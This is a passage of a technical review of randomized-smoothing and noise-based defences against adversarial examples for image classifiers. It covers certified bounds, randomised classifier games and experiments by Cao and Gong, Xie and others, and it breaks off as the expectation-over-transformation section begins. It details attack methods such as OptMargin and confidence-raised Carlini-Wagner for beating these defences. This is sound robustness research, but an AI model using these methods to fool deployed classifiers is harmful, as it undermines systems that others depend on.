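*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of provably robust networks, describes another way to derive the result. If $\hat f(x)$ is the probability of the correct label under noise, then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat f(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, however abruptly $f$ itself changes.

### What each success rate costs

Let $q$ be the attacker's success rate on a single draw, that is, the probability of a wrong label. Rearranging the bound gives the smallest budget that can achieve it:

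$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$$

In the flat-boundary example, where σ = 0.25 and the clean image is 0.5 from the boundary, $p$ is 97.7% and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2. An attack needs a perturbation of size at least 0.5 to succeed on 50% of draws, 0.82 for 90%, 1.08 for 99%, and 1.27 for 99.9%.

An attack perpendicular to a flat boundary reaches a depth of $\varepsilon-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ past it, so it succeeds with probability $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma-\Phi^{-1}(p))$, the highest value the bound allows. This probability does not depend on the logit margin κ, and no choice of κ, loss function or number of steps can raise it for the same budget. Raising κ helps only because it makes the attacker use more of the budget, and a larger perturbation succeeds more reliably.

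The same formula applies to the curved boundary in the earlier example. There the noise also moves the boundary away from the clean image, which raises $p$ to 99.87% and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ to 3. A 50% chance of success now requires a perturbation of size 0.75, while a minimum-norm attack on the plain classifier uses only 0.5.

This gives a way to predict high recovery rates without measuring curvature. If the nearest boundary of the plain classifier is a distance $m$ from the clean image, noise restores the correct label to a minimum-norm adversarial example with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-m/\sigma)$. With $p$ = 99%, $m$ = 0.2 and σ = 0.25, this lower bound is about 94%.

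The required budgets are large only if the classifier copes well with noise. If $p$ is 60% at σ = 0.25, the bound permits even odds of success for a budget of 0.06. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that the predictions of a network trained only on clean images can vary substantially under noise, which is why practical systems usually train on noisy images too. Stronger noise raises the factor σ but tends to lower $p$. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed network of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% provably kept the correct label under any alteration with an L2 size below 0.5. At σ = 1, it labelled 44% correctly, and 12% provably kept the correct label under alterations below 3.

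An attacker who requires a particular wrong label may need a larger budget. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the bound in both directions, so it also limits how fast the probability of a chosen class can rise. If the classifier assigns that class to 0.1% of noisy copies of the example's clean image, a success rate of 97.7% requires a budget of at least 1.27, compared with 1.0 for any wrong label.

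With many classes, an attacker can also cause errors on most draws and still lose the vote, because the errors are spread over several labels. For this case Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote cannot change within a radius of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the commonest label and the runner-up. With $p_A$ = 80%, $p_B$ = 5% and σ = 0.25, the vote is safe up to 0.31, although the bound allows errors on more than half the draws from 0.21 onwards.

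All these formulas assume that every noisy copy is counted in the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) points out that if a system discards some copies before voting, the share of correct labels among the rest is the wrong number to use for $p$. Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten and labels 90% of the rest correctly. Only 9% of all the noisy copies are both kept and correct, so the vote can change well inside the radius that $p$ = 90% would suggest.

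### Confidence without noise and error under noise

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the confidence that an attacker sees on the plain classifier as the lead of the best wrong class over the correct class at a single image. It defines $q$ as the probability that this lead is at least zero when the image receives a random perturbation. An attacker who raises κ demands a larger lead on the plain classifier, but success against a randomised classifier depends on $q$.

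A classifier's confidence in an error with and without noise can differ by any amount. Suppose a wrong class has a logit lead of 1,000 everywhere within a distance of 1 from the adversarial example, and the classifier predicts the correct class everywhere farther away. Without noise, the classifier is almost 100% confident in the error, but noise with σ = 0.25 moves practically every copy of a CIFAR-10 image out of that region and restores the correct label. High confidence therefore helps the attacker only to the extent that a large region of error surrounds the example.

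### Whole test sets and other norms

The bound so far requires $p$ for each image. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, prove a limit on the average error rate that does not. With Gaussian input noise and an L2 budget of ε, an attack can raise this rate by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

This is the largest fall that the smoothing bound permits for any $p$, and it occurs when $\Phi^{-1}(p)=\varepsilon/2\sigma$. At σ = 0.25, it is 68 percentage points for a budget of 0.5 and 95 points for a budget of 1.0. The flat-boundary example at full budget reaches this limit, as its error rate rises from 2.3% to 97.7%. Most images have a different $p$ and lose less, so the limit is usually pessimistic.

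For an L∞ budget, both results are much weaker. An alteration of 8/255 per pixel can have an L2 norm of 1.74 on CIFAR-10. To guarantee that the attacker does no better than even odds at σ = 0.25, the classifier could mislabel at most about two in a trillion noisy copies of the clean image. No proof that uses only the class probabilities can avoid this, because Cohen and colleagues show that the alterations such a proof can rule out form exactly an L2 ball. They suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) confirms that different distributions certify different shapes of perturbation, but each requires its own calculation, and the simple formula in $\Phi^{-1}$ is specific to Gaussian noise.

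### Attacking a random choice among classifiers

Adding noise to the input is one way to choose a classifier at random, since each draw η defines a slightly different classifier $f(x+\eta)$. Game theory covers the general case, in which a defender draws one classifier from a set and an attacker chooses how to alter the input without knowing which classifier was drawn.

Suppose an image lies 0.5 from the boundary of each of two linear classifiers, and the shortest paths to these boundaries point 120 degrees apart. The defender picks either classifier with probability one half. With a budget between 0.5 and 1.0, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both, so the success rate is 50%. With a budget of 1.0, the attacker can reach the corner where both are wrong, and the attack always succeeds.

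Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, study this game for a finite set of classifiers and show that the attacker may also need to randomise. In the example, if the attacker always used the same alteration of 0.6, one classifier would always be correct, and a defender who knew which one could switch to it. If the attacker chooses between the two alterations by tossing a coin, each classifier is wrong half the time. To find the best mixture for any finite set, Perdomo and Singer repeatedly compute the attacker's best alteration against the defender's current probabilities, then move probability towards the classifiers that made fewer errors. With $n$ classifiers, this comes within $\gamma$ of the game's equilibrium value after a number of rounds proportional to $\ln n/\gamma^2$.

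The hard step is computing the best alteration, which takes polynomial time for a fixed number of linear classifiers but is NP-hard in general when their number grows with the dimension of the data. If some alteration within the budget fools every binary linear classifier in the set, projected gradient descent can approximate it by minimising a weighted sum of penalties, one for each classifier. Each penalty falls to zero once its classifier is wrong, as the Carlini-Wagner penalty does at κ = 0, so the attack gains nothing by making one classifier more confidently wrong while another is still right. The analysis uses the L2 norm, though Perdomo and Singer extend it to others, including L∞.

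*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) shows that following the average gradient can fail even when a good attack exists. In the example above, the average gradient points midway between the two boundaries. Altering the input by 0.6 in that direction moves it only 0.3 closer to each boundary and fools neither classifier. Attacking the classifiers one at a time avoids this failure but can miss a small region where both are wrong. The paper's proposed method has guarantees only for binary linear classifiers.

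### When a deterministic classifier does as well

Early theory favoured randomisation. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, consider two classes and an attacker who is penalised either for each example changed or for the average length of the changes. They prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better. The second classifier is the best reply to the optimal attack on the first, so an attack that works on one tends to fail on the other. If the penalty is on length, the optimal attack is a minimum-norm attack, which moves each example within reach exactly onto the decision boundary and leaves the others unchanged.

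Their theorems allow an L2 or L∞ budget, but the length penalty must use a norm that comes from an inner product, so it can be L2 but not L∞. Their mixture kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ attack, against 42% for a single adversarially trained network. That attack averaged over the two classifiers. According to the *Lattice Climber* paper, a later attack that targeted them one at a time reduced the mixture's accuracy considerably. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, likewise report that existing random mixtures are more vulnerable than their designers claimed.

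*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) also argues for randomisation, but with no penalty on the attacker. When both sides may randomise, an attacker who must commit before seeing the classifier can do as much damage as one who sees the defender's probabilities first. According to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), this requires a bounded loss and a mild continuity condition. But the result does not imply that the defender's best strategy has to be random.

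*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack as any given randomised one. Let $h(x)$ be the randomised classifier's probability of answering "class 1". Each threshold α between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that answers "class 1" when $h(x)$ exceeds α. The average error of these classifiers under attack, taken over all thresholds, is no higher than the randomised classifier's, so at least one of them must do as well or better. For input noise, that classifier is a vote over infinitely many draws, except that the share needed to win may differ from one half. The result holds for both L2 and L∞.

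It assumes that the defender can use the thresholded classifier. If the defender has only linear classifiers, for example, a mixture can be strictly better than any one of them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure the possible gain at each example as the share of classifiers that an attacker can fool with a separate alteration for each, minus the largest share that a single alteration can fool. In the two-classifier example, this gap is one half at a budget of 0.6 and zero at 1.0.

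No one can compute a vote over infinitely many draws, so *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) instead fixes a finite list of random draws in advance and uses it for every image. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, so squaring the number of attacks only doubles the length of the list.

With three or more classes, randomness can help even a defender who is free to use any classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely points, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbours to a common point. A deterministic classifier must give each common point a single label, so it can protect at most two of the five points and its error rate is at least 60%. A randomised classifier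 can pick each of the two possible labels half the time at each common point, which limits its error rate to 50%.

The advantage can be much larger. Suppose there are $K$ classes and the attacker can move any two points to the same place, but never three. A deterministic classifier protects only one point in $K$, while a randomised one protects each point half the time. With ten classes, the error rates are 90% and 50%. This arrangement is possible in L2 but not in L∞, where if every pair of alteration regions overlaps, all the regions share a point. More elaborate versions of the ring work in L∞ and also bring the advantage close to 50 percentage points.

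These results concern the best possible randomised classifier for a finite set of data points, and a network with Gaussian noise may perform much worse. Nobody has yet extended the analysis to continuous data, and the optimum can be very sensitive to where the points lie. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes three classes whose points the attacker can only just move to the same place. The lowest achievable error rate is then two thirds, but if one of the points is even slightly farther away, it falls to one third.

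## Experiments with attacks made without knowledge of the noise

The most direct way to measure recovery is to vary the strength of an attack made without knowledge of the noise and count how often noise restores the correct label. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2017 to 2020 and used networks that are now old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show the same trend on newer models, with noise restoring the correct label less often as attacks get stronger. The exception is one recent defence, which recovers the labels of strongly attacked images about as often as those of weakly attacked ones.

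### Voting over a cube of nearby images

Cao and Gong ran the most thorough of the early experiments for *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017). Their classifier draws 1,000 points at random from a cube centred on the image, labels each point with an ordinary network, and returns the most common label. Drawing a point from a cube of radius $r$ is the same as adding uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$ to each pixel.

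They chose the radius without using any adversarial examples. They raised $r$ from zero in steps of 0.01 as long as the vote was at least as accurate as the plain network on 5,000 clean images set aside for the purpose. This gave a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and only 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% and 90.1%, the same as without the vote.

They then took 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong labels, making 900 attempts per attack. An attempt counted as a success only if the classifier returned the label the attacker had chosen. Two of the attacks, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and the saliency map attack, limit the number of pixels changed, known as the L0 norm. The saliency map attack changes one or two pixels at a time.

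| Targeted attack | MNIST, plain | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 29% |
| Fast gradient sign | 38% | 11% | 72% | 50% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 100% | 19.1% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Saliency map (L0) | 100% | 53% | 100% | 78% |

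Every attack in the table looked for a small alteration that only just succeeded, and the attacks that were better at this did worse against the vote. On MNIST, the saliency map attack changed 72 pixels on average and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack only 19. Both fooled the plain network every time, but the saliency map attack succeeded against the vote almost three times as often, presumably because its examples lay farther past the boundary.

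The iterative gradient sign attack on CIFAR-10 seems to break this pattern. Its average alteration was 0.008 per pixel, hardly more than the 0.007 of the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack, but it succeeded about ten times as often. A plausible explanation is its step size. Each step moved every pixel by 1/256, which is up to 0.22 in L2 over a CIFAR-10 image, while the noise in the cube has a standard deviation of only 0.012 in any one direction. An attack that overshot the boundary by even a fraction of one step would therefore end far past it relative to the noise. On MNIST, where the same step measures at most 0.11 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17, the attack almost never succeeded.

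The vote can be wrong even when a targeted attack fails. Cao and Gong also scored the Carlini-Wagner L2 examples as an untargeted attack, counting a success if the vote mislabelled any of an image's nine altered versions. The success rate was then 19% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the targeted success rate of 0.2% amounts to about two successes in 900 attempts, which cannot account for 19 images out of 100. On most of those images, the vote must have returned a label that was neither the correct one nor the attacker's choice. DeepFool, which is untargeted by design and makes slightly larger alterations, reached 34% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10.

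### Raising κ and stretching the alteration

The same vote gave almost no protection when the attacker required a confident error. On MNIST, the targeted L2 attack succeeded every time at a κ of about 20, with alterations 70% larger on average than at κ = 0. On CIFAR-10, it also succeeded every time, with alterations twice as large as at κ = 0. The network, the attack algorithm and the vote were unchanged, so this is some of the clearest evidence that confidence, and the depth that comes with it, determines whether noise restores the label.

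The increases of 70% and 100% apply to an attacker who uses one value of κ for every image. That value has to be high enough for the image that is hardest to attack, so it alters the others more than necessary. Cao and Gong also tried values up to 40 on each image and kept the smallest alteration that fooled the vote. This attack still succeeded every time, and the average alteration rose only from 2.01 to 2.65 on MNIST and from 0.18 to 0.26 on CIFAR-10, increases of about 32% and 44%. To choose κ this way, the attacker has to test candidates on the defended classifier or a copy of it. Cao and Gong allow this because they assume the attacker knows every detail of the defence. The only reason they computed the attacks on the plain network is that the vote cannot be differentiated.

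Multiplying a finished alteration by a constant takes less computation but succeeds less often for the same distortion. On MNIST, enlarging the κ = 0 alterations by 25% gave a success rate of 50%, and doubling them gave 64%, the highest rate any enlargement achieved. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the L∞ alterations worked best. They succeeded half the time at 1.75 times their original size and 85% of the time at 2.8 times.

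Beyond those sizes, the success rate fell. Stretching follows a straight line, which eventually leaves the region of the attacker's chosen class and enters another. Raising κ requires solving the problem again under a stricter requirement, so the alteration can change direction and stay inside the region. The comparison slightly understates the success of stretching for an attacker who would accept any wrong label, since a third class would also count.

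### Random resizing and padding

The defence of Xie and colleagues moves and rescales the picture instead of adding noise to each pixel. They tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks labelled correctly. The table gives the accuracy of two of these networks under attack, with and without the randomisation. It includes the fast gradient sign method with limits of 2, 5 and 10 brightness levels out of 255 on the change to each pixel.

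| Attack | Inception-v3, plain | Inception-v3, randomised | ResNet-101, plain | ResNet-101, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 26.3% | 71.8% |
| Fast gradient sign, 5 | 31.1% | 54.5% | 20.4% | 54.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 20.4% | 46.1% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 0% | 97.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0% | 96.9% | 0% | 97.1% |

The two attacks that fooled the plain networks every time had almost no effect on the randomised ones. The randomised Inception-v3 was slightly more accurate after DeepFool than on clean images, where its accuracy was 97.3%. Xie and colleagues think this is because an attack with many steps fits one network too closely, while a single large step produces a cruder alteration that survives more changes.

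Their experiment cannot separate this explanation from one based on depth. Both of their many-step attacks minimised the size of the alteration, and their only fixed-budget attack took a single step. They did not try a many-step attack with a fixed budget, such as PGD, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

The three rows for the fast gradient sign method are more informative, because they differ only in the size of the alteration. The budget does not affect the direction in which the method moves each pixel. On Inception-v3, larger budgets hardly changed the method's success against the plain network, so tests on that network alone would have given no reason to prefer them, but the randomised network did steadily worse as the budget grew. Assuming the randomised network still correctly classified every image that had not fooled the plain network, it also correctly classified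 about 48% of the images that had at a budget of 2, and 29% at a budget of 10.

Enlarging the images very slightly was enough to undo nearly all the minimum-norm attacks, which aim for the smallest alteration. When Xie and colleagues enlarged 500 images from 330 to 331 pixels square, Inception-v3 labelled 99.4% of the DeepFool examples and 97.8% of the Carlini-Wagner examples correctly. Random changes of brightness were less effective, bringing accuracy back to 79.4% after DeepFool but only to 34.5% after Carlini-Wagner.

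In a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, the method came second among 107 defences. The entry averaged predictions over 30 random arrangements and used a network trained on adversarial examples. It scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, compared with 0.773 for that network alone.

### The recovery window

Dziedzic and Krishnan examined how much the kind of disturbance matters by comparing three types of random noise (Gaussian, uniform and Laplace) with three deterministic ways of degrading a picture: removing its high frequencies, reducing the number of colour levels, and keeping only the largest components of a matrix decomposition. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and an ImageNet network with the Carlini-Wagner attack, both tuned to keep the distance from the original image small. Their version of PGD, from the Foolbox toolkit, was closer to a minimum-norm attack than to the fixed-budget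 attack usually called PGD.

Without a defence, the attacks reduced accuracy to zero. Each kind of disturbance could restore it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images. The best results came at nearly the same L2 size of disturbance in every case. Randomness is therefore unnecessary against an attacker who does not know about the defence, and a fixed form of compression that disturbs the image by the same amount works just as well.

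Voting over several noisy copies of an image was more accurate than using a single noisy prediction. With uniform noise on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of the benefit came from the first 16 copies, and at the best noise level a vote over 128 copies was within three percentage points of clean accuracy. The correct label must therefore have been the most common prediction under noise for most of these examples, which again suggests a curved boundary.

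Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked a single ImageNet photograph at a series of increasing strengths. They added Gaussian noise at many levels to each altered image and classified it 100 times per level. After a weak attack, faint noise left the wrong label in place, moderate noise restored the correct one, and strong noise produced unrelated labels. They call the range of noise levels that restores the correct label the recovery window. The window was wide for tiny alterations and narrowed as the alterations grew, until no level of noise recovered the label.

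The two edges of this window have different causes. At the lower edge, the noise has just become strong enough to undo the attack. In the curved model described earlier, where $m$ is the depth of the example and $B$ the total curvature, the correct label returns on more than half the draws when

$$\sigma>\sqrt{\frac{2m}{B}}$$

With $B=8$, σ must be above 0.07 for an example 0.02 deep and above 0.35 for one 0.5 deep. The upper limit on σ depends on how much noise the network can tolerate on any picture. On clean CIFAR-10 images, uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel lowered accuracy by one percentage point, but noise of up to 0.1 lowered it to 70.7%. As an attack goes deeper, the lower limit rises towards the upper limit, which the defender cannot easily change.

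One photograph is a small sample, but Dziedzic and Krishnan report a similarly narrow window for heartbeat recordings, where the defender's perturbation worked only if its L2 norm was between 0.7 and 1.6. They also recovered fewer images after targeted attacks than after untargeted ones, which they link to weaker gradients for the wrong class in the targeted case.

### When the attacker assumes the wrong disturbance

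Increasing the alteration blindly is wasteful, so Dziedzic and Krishnan also tried an attacker who knows that some disturbance is in use but must guess which one. This attacker runs a Carlini-Wagner attack, sends its output through the assumed disturbance once, and accepts the result if the label is wrong. The table gives the accuracy of several defences on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images when the attacker assumes each disturbance in turn.

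| Attacker assumes | Fewer colours | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 93.0% | 92.5% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| High frequencies removed | 80.8% | 81.2% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Fewer colours | 0.7% | 47.3% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7% | 51.5% | 61.8% | 60.2% |
| Uniform noise | 30.3% | 30.2% | 48.1% | 51.6% |
| Laplace noise | 23.4% | 23.8% | 39.2% | 46.7% |

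Assuming Laplace noise works best for the attacker against all four defences except reduced colour, where a correct guess works better. Assuming that the defence removes high frequencies helps least. The paper attributes the advantage of assuming uniform rather than Gaussian noise to the higher level of the uniform noise. This fits the general rule that examples made to withstand a strong disturbance also withstand weaker ones. On ImageNet, attacks that assumed Laplace noise reduced accuracy to about 30% when the defence used Gaussian or uniform noise and to 50% when it used Laplace noise.

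When the attacker's guess is right, accuracy falls below 1% for reduced colour, which is not random, but stays near 50% for all three kinds of noise. A figure near 50% is roughly what to expect from an attack that keeps its alteration small and stops after one favourable draw, because it tends to stop near the point where the classifier is as likely to be right as wrong on the next draw. According to the paper's text, the Laplace attack leaves randomised defences with at most about 23.8% accuracy, but the paper's table gives that figure for Gaussian noise alone.

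### Repeats from 2025 and 2026

Several recent experiments use CLIP, a model that labels a picture by comparing it with a short written description of each class. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, attacked it with PGD at a fixed budget, then added uniform noise and measured how far the model's internal representation of each image moved. When the noise was at most 4/255 per pixel, the representations of attacked images moved less than those of clean ones, and only under stronger noise did they move more. Xing and colleagues call this false stability. Earlier work had found adversarial images more sensitive to small noise than clean images.

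False stability is easy to understand if the examples lie deep inside the region of error, since weak noise then leaves them there. The measurement supports this reading only indirectly, though, because it tracks movement of the representation rather than changes of label. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) finds the same switch between weak and strong noise. It also finds that sufficiently strong uniform noise works about as well as Gaussian noise, as Dziedzic and Krishnan's older comparison would suggest.

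In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) ran ten steps of PGD against undefended CLIP on 12 datasets, then measured how much accuracy several defences recovered. The best existing defence averages the model's representation over copies of the image with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, then moves the image's own representation towards that average by 1.2 times the distance between them. Its accuracy was 55.9% at an attack budget of 1/255, 49.6% at 4/255, 30.8% at 8/255 and 13.3% at 16/255. When Malik and colleagues varied σ with everything else fixed, small amounts of noise worked best against weak attacks and larger amounts against strong ones, but stronger noise also reduced accuracy on clean images.

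Their own defence sets the noise separately for each image. It compares how far the representation moves under weak and strong noise, and applies more noise when the difference is relatively large. (DNNShield, a detector, similarly adjusts its random disturbance to the classifier's confidence.) With their defence, accuracy stayed between 58% and 61% at all four budgets and was 65.4% on clean images, close to the 66.5% of undefended CLIP. A much larger budget does not always close the recovery window, at least when the attacker is unaware of the defence.

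It is less clear how much of this gain comes from better-chosen noise. The new defence also pushes the representation twice the distance to the noisy average, compared with 1.2 times for the fixed-noise version, and this larger push may account for part of the gain.

*DRIFT* (2025), which tests a defence based on filtered versions of the input, reports a gentler decline. Under PGD attacks that ignored the defence, an image transformer's accuracy fell from 76.1% at a budget of 2/255 to 58.6% at 20/255. Shallow examples can also be exploited without noise. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attack each adversarial example a second time, lowering the confidence in its current label until the label changes. The new label was correct at least 91% of the time for each of seven attacks, run at Foolbox's default settings, on each of three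 image datasets. Morimoto and colleagues attribute this to the examples being close to the boundary, and expect examples farther away to be harder to correct.

### Whether extra distortion counts as a defence

Cao and Gong also count a defence as effective if it forces the attacker to make larger alterations, and they do not claim to eliminate adversarial examples. Their definition is reasonable because an altered image is an adversarial example only if a person would still give it the original label, and larger alterations make that less likely. At κ = 20, many of their altered digits fail that test, including a 2 pushed towards 9, a 4 pushed towards 0 and a 9 pushed towards 1. One of the digits with doubled alterations was originally a 5 but is hard to read as one. The reported success rates include such cases, so the true rates are lower.

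This reply is much weaker for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the average alteration at κ = 0 measured 0.19 in L2. Doubling it to 0.38 typically changes each of an image's 3,072 numbers by less than 2 brightness levels out of 255, far below the common budget of 8. Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that the alterations that closed the recovery window on their ImageNet photograph were still imperceptible. They conclude that disturbing the input is not an effective defence.

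The disagreement is about how much the attacker can alter the image. If noise raises the smallest successful alteration from 0.19 to 0.38, it stops an attacker limited to 0.3 but not one allowed 0.5. Requiring the extra distortion helps the defender if there is an independent reason to think that attackers cannot alter an image that much. Legibility provides such a reason for handwritten digits but not for CIFAR-10 photographs, where a defender would need another argument for a limit in the range where noise helps.

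Average distortion can also be misleading when success rates differ. At κ = 0, the few MNIST attempts that fooled the vote had an average distortion of 0.91, less than half the 2.01 on the plain network. The average is lower because it covers only a small and unusual set of attempts, not because the vote made the network easier to fool. The comparison is fair only where both success rates are 100%, as they are at high κ.

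These experiments measure the extra distortion needed by an attacker who never optimises against the noise. An attack that aims directly for a large region of error may need a smaller alteration, and He, Li and Song designed OptMargin to evade region-based classification in this way. The increases of 70% and 100% are therefore upper limits on the average extra distortion needed to overcome the vote, as are the lower figures for κ chosen image by image. For the same reason, *DRIFT* describes accuracy under attacks that ignore the defence as an upper bound on robustness. A high success rate in such a test is enough to show that a defence fails, but a low one may mean only that the attack did not take the defence into account.

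Xie and colleagues gave an early measure of how much ignoring the randomisation can weaken an attack. When the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks ignored it, Inception-v3 with randomisation labelled more than 96% of the examples from each correctly. When the attacker included one fixed arrangement of padding in the network, accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner examples was still 97.4%. When the attacker used 21 arrangements at once, on 500 images, accuracy fell to 62.9% for Carlini-Wagner and 81.3% for DeepFool.

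## Experiments in which the attacker allows for the noise

An attacker who knows the noise distribution can search directly for a wrong label that persists under noise, instead of raising the classifier's confidence and hoping that stability follows. Such attacks have succeeded without requiring high confidence in the wrong label, so confidence is only a rough substitute for stability. They have also broken most early randomised defences. Some defences from 2025 and 2026 have held up better, but their measured accuracy can depend heavily on how many noise draws the attacker averages over.

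### A stable error without confidence

He and colleagues designed OptMargin to fool Cao and Gong's region-based vote. It takes the Carlini-Wagner L2 objective and applies the penalty at 20 points instead of one:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\Big(Z(x'+v_i)_y-\max_{j\neq y}Z(x'+v_i)_j,\ 0\Big)$$

One of the 20 points is the adversarial example itself. The other 19 lie at a set distance from it, in random directions that are at right angles to one another and stay the same throughout the attack. The zero in the formula means that κ = 0, so the wrong class only has to tie for the highest score at each point.

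The flat-boundary model shows why so few points can be enough. On MNIST, the 19 points were at a root-mean-square (RMS) distance of 0.3 (the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels). The component of each displacement towards the boundary is then roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the largest of 19 such components averages about 0.55. The example must therefore be about 0.55 past the boundary for all the points to have the wrong label. The noise in the vote has a standard deviation of only 0.17 in any one direction, so an example that far past the boundary keeps its wrong label on 99.9% of draws.

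He et al. tested the attack on 100 images from each dataset, with a vote over 100 nearby points. They used ordinary networks and networks adversarially trained on PGD examples. The table gives the accuracy of the vote. The fast gradient sign method had a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
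|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 95% | 89% | 71% | 79% |
| Fast gradient sign | 16% | 54% | 16% | 55% |
| OptMargin | 1% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Both the Carlini-Wagner attack and OptMargin used κ = 0, so the difference between them comes from the 19 extra points. On 450 ImageNet photographs, the vote's accuracy was 66% on clean images, 64% after the Carlini-Wagner attack and 16% after OptMargin.

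The vote did little against the fast gradient sign method and in one case reduced accuracy. The adversarially trained MNIST network labelled 94% of those examples correctly without the vote and only 54% with it. According to He and colleagues, adversarial training had brought the boundaries closer to the clean MNIST images, which made the network less tolerant of random noise.

The average RMS distortion on MNIST was 0.073 for the attack with κ = 0, 0.158 for OptMargin and 0.214 for κ = 40. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.82, 1.13 and 2.86 brightness levels out of 255. OptMargin therefore appears to need much less distortion than a high-confidence attack, but the comparison with κ = 40 favours OptMargin. He and colleagues did not test the κ = 40 examples against the vote, and Cao and Gong had needed a κ of only about 20.

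Cao and Gong's best attack, which chose κ separately for each image, had an average L2 distortion of 2.65 on MNIST and 0.26 on CIFAR-10. In the same units, OptMargin averaged 4.4 and 0.25, so it needed about the same distortion on CIFAR-10 and considerably more on MNIST. The comparison is loose because the networks differed and Cao and Gong's attack had to produce a particular wrong label. Some of OptMargin's extra distortion on MNIST probably comes from placing its 19 points farther out than the vote usually samples. The experiment shows that an attack can succeed without high confidence, but it doesn't show that such an attack needs less distortion.

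Aiming for high confidence worked much less well on the adversarially trained networks. With κ = 40, the attack found an example for only 28% of the MNIST images, while OptMargin found one for every image. On CIFAR-10, the κ = 40 attack succeeded on 73% of images, and its average distortion was 37.4 brightness levels, compared with 4.08 for OptMargin. A lead of 40 was evidently very hard to reach on these networks, although much smaller changes to the images were enough to cause errors that survived the noise.

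### How much room the error has

He and colleagues also measured how far each image could move before its label changed, in 1,000 random directions on CIFAR-10 and 1,568 on MNIST. For OptMargin examples, the median distance was greater than the typical distance of the points sampled for the vote, so most votes went to the wrong class. Clean images could move farther still. On MNIST, the original class was also less common among the neighbours of OptMargin examples, so noise strong enough to remove the wrong label would often produce another wrong one.

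These differences allowed a small neural network to tell the two kinds of image apart. Its inputs were the sorted distances and three numbers measuring how much a few classes dominated the surroundings. On MNIST, it flagged 9.6% of clean images by mistake and missed 7.2% of OptMargin examples. He and colleagues report the worse of these results as 90.4% accuracy. A version trained only on examples from the κ = 0 attack missed 74.1% of OptMargin examples.

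The measurements took up to 70 seconds per image, and nobody had yet designed an attack against the detector. The detector was also close to useless against fast gradient sign examples on ImageNet, where it flagged 39% of clean images and missed 41% of attacked ones. Those examples used the whole perturbation budget of 8/255, and the regions around them in input space were more like those around clean images.

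### Expectation over transformation

OptMargin protects the error against one fixed sample of noise. Expectation over transformation draws a fresh sample at every step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, apply it to classifiers that transform the input at random, using the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

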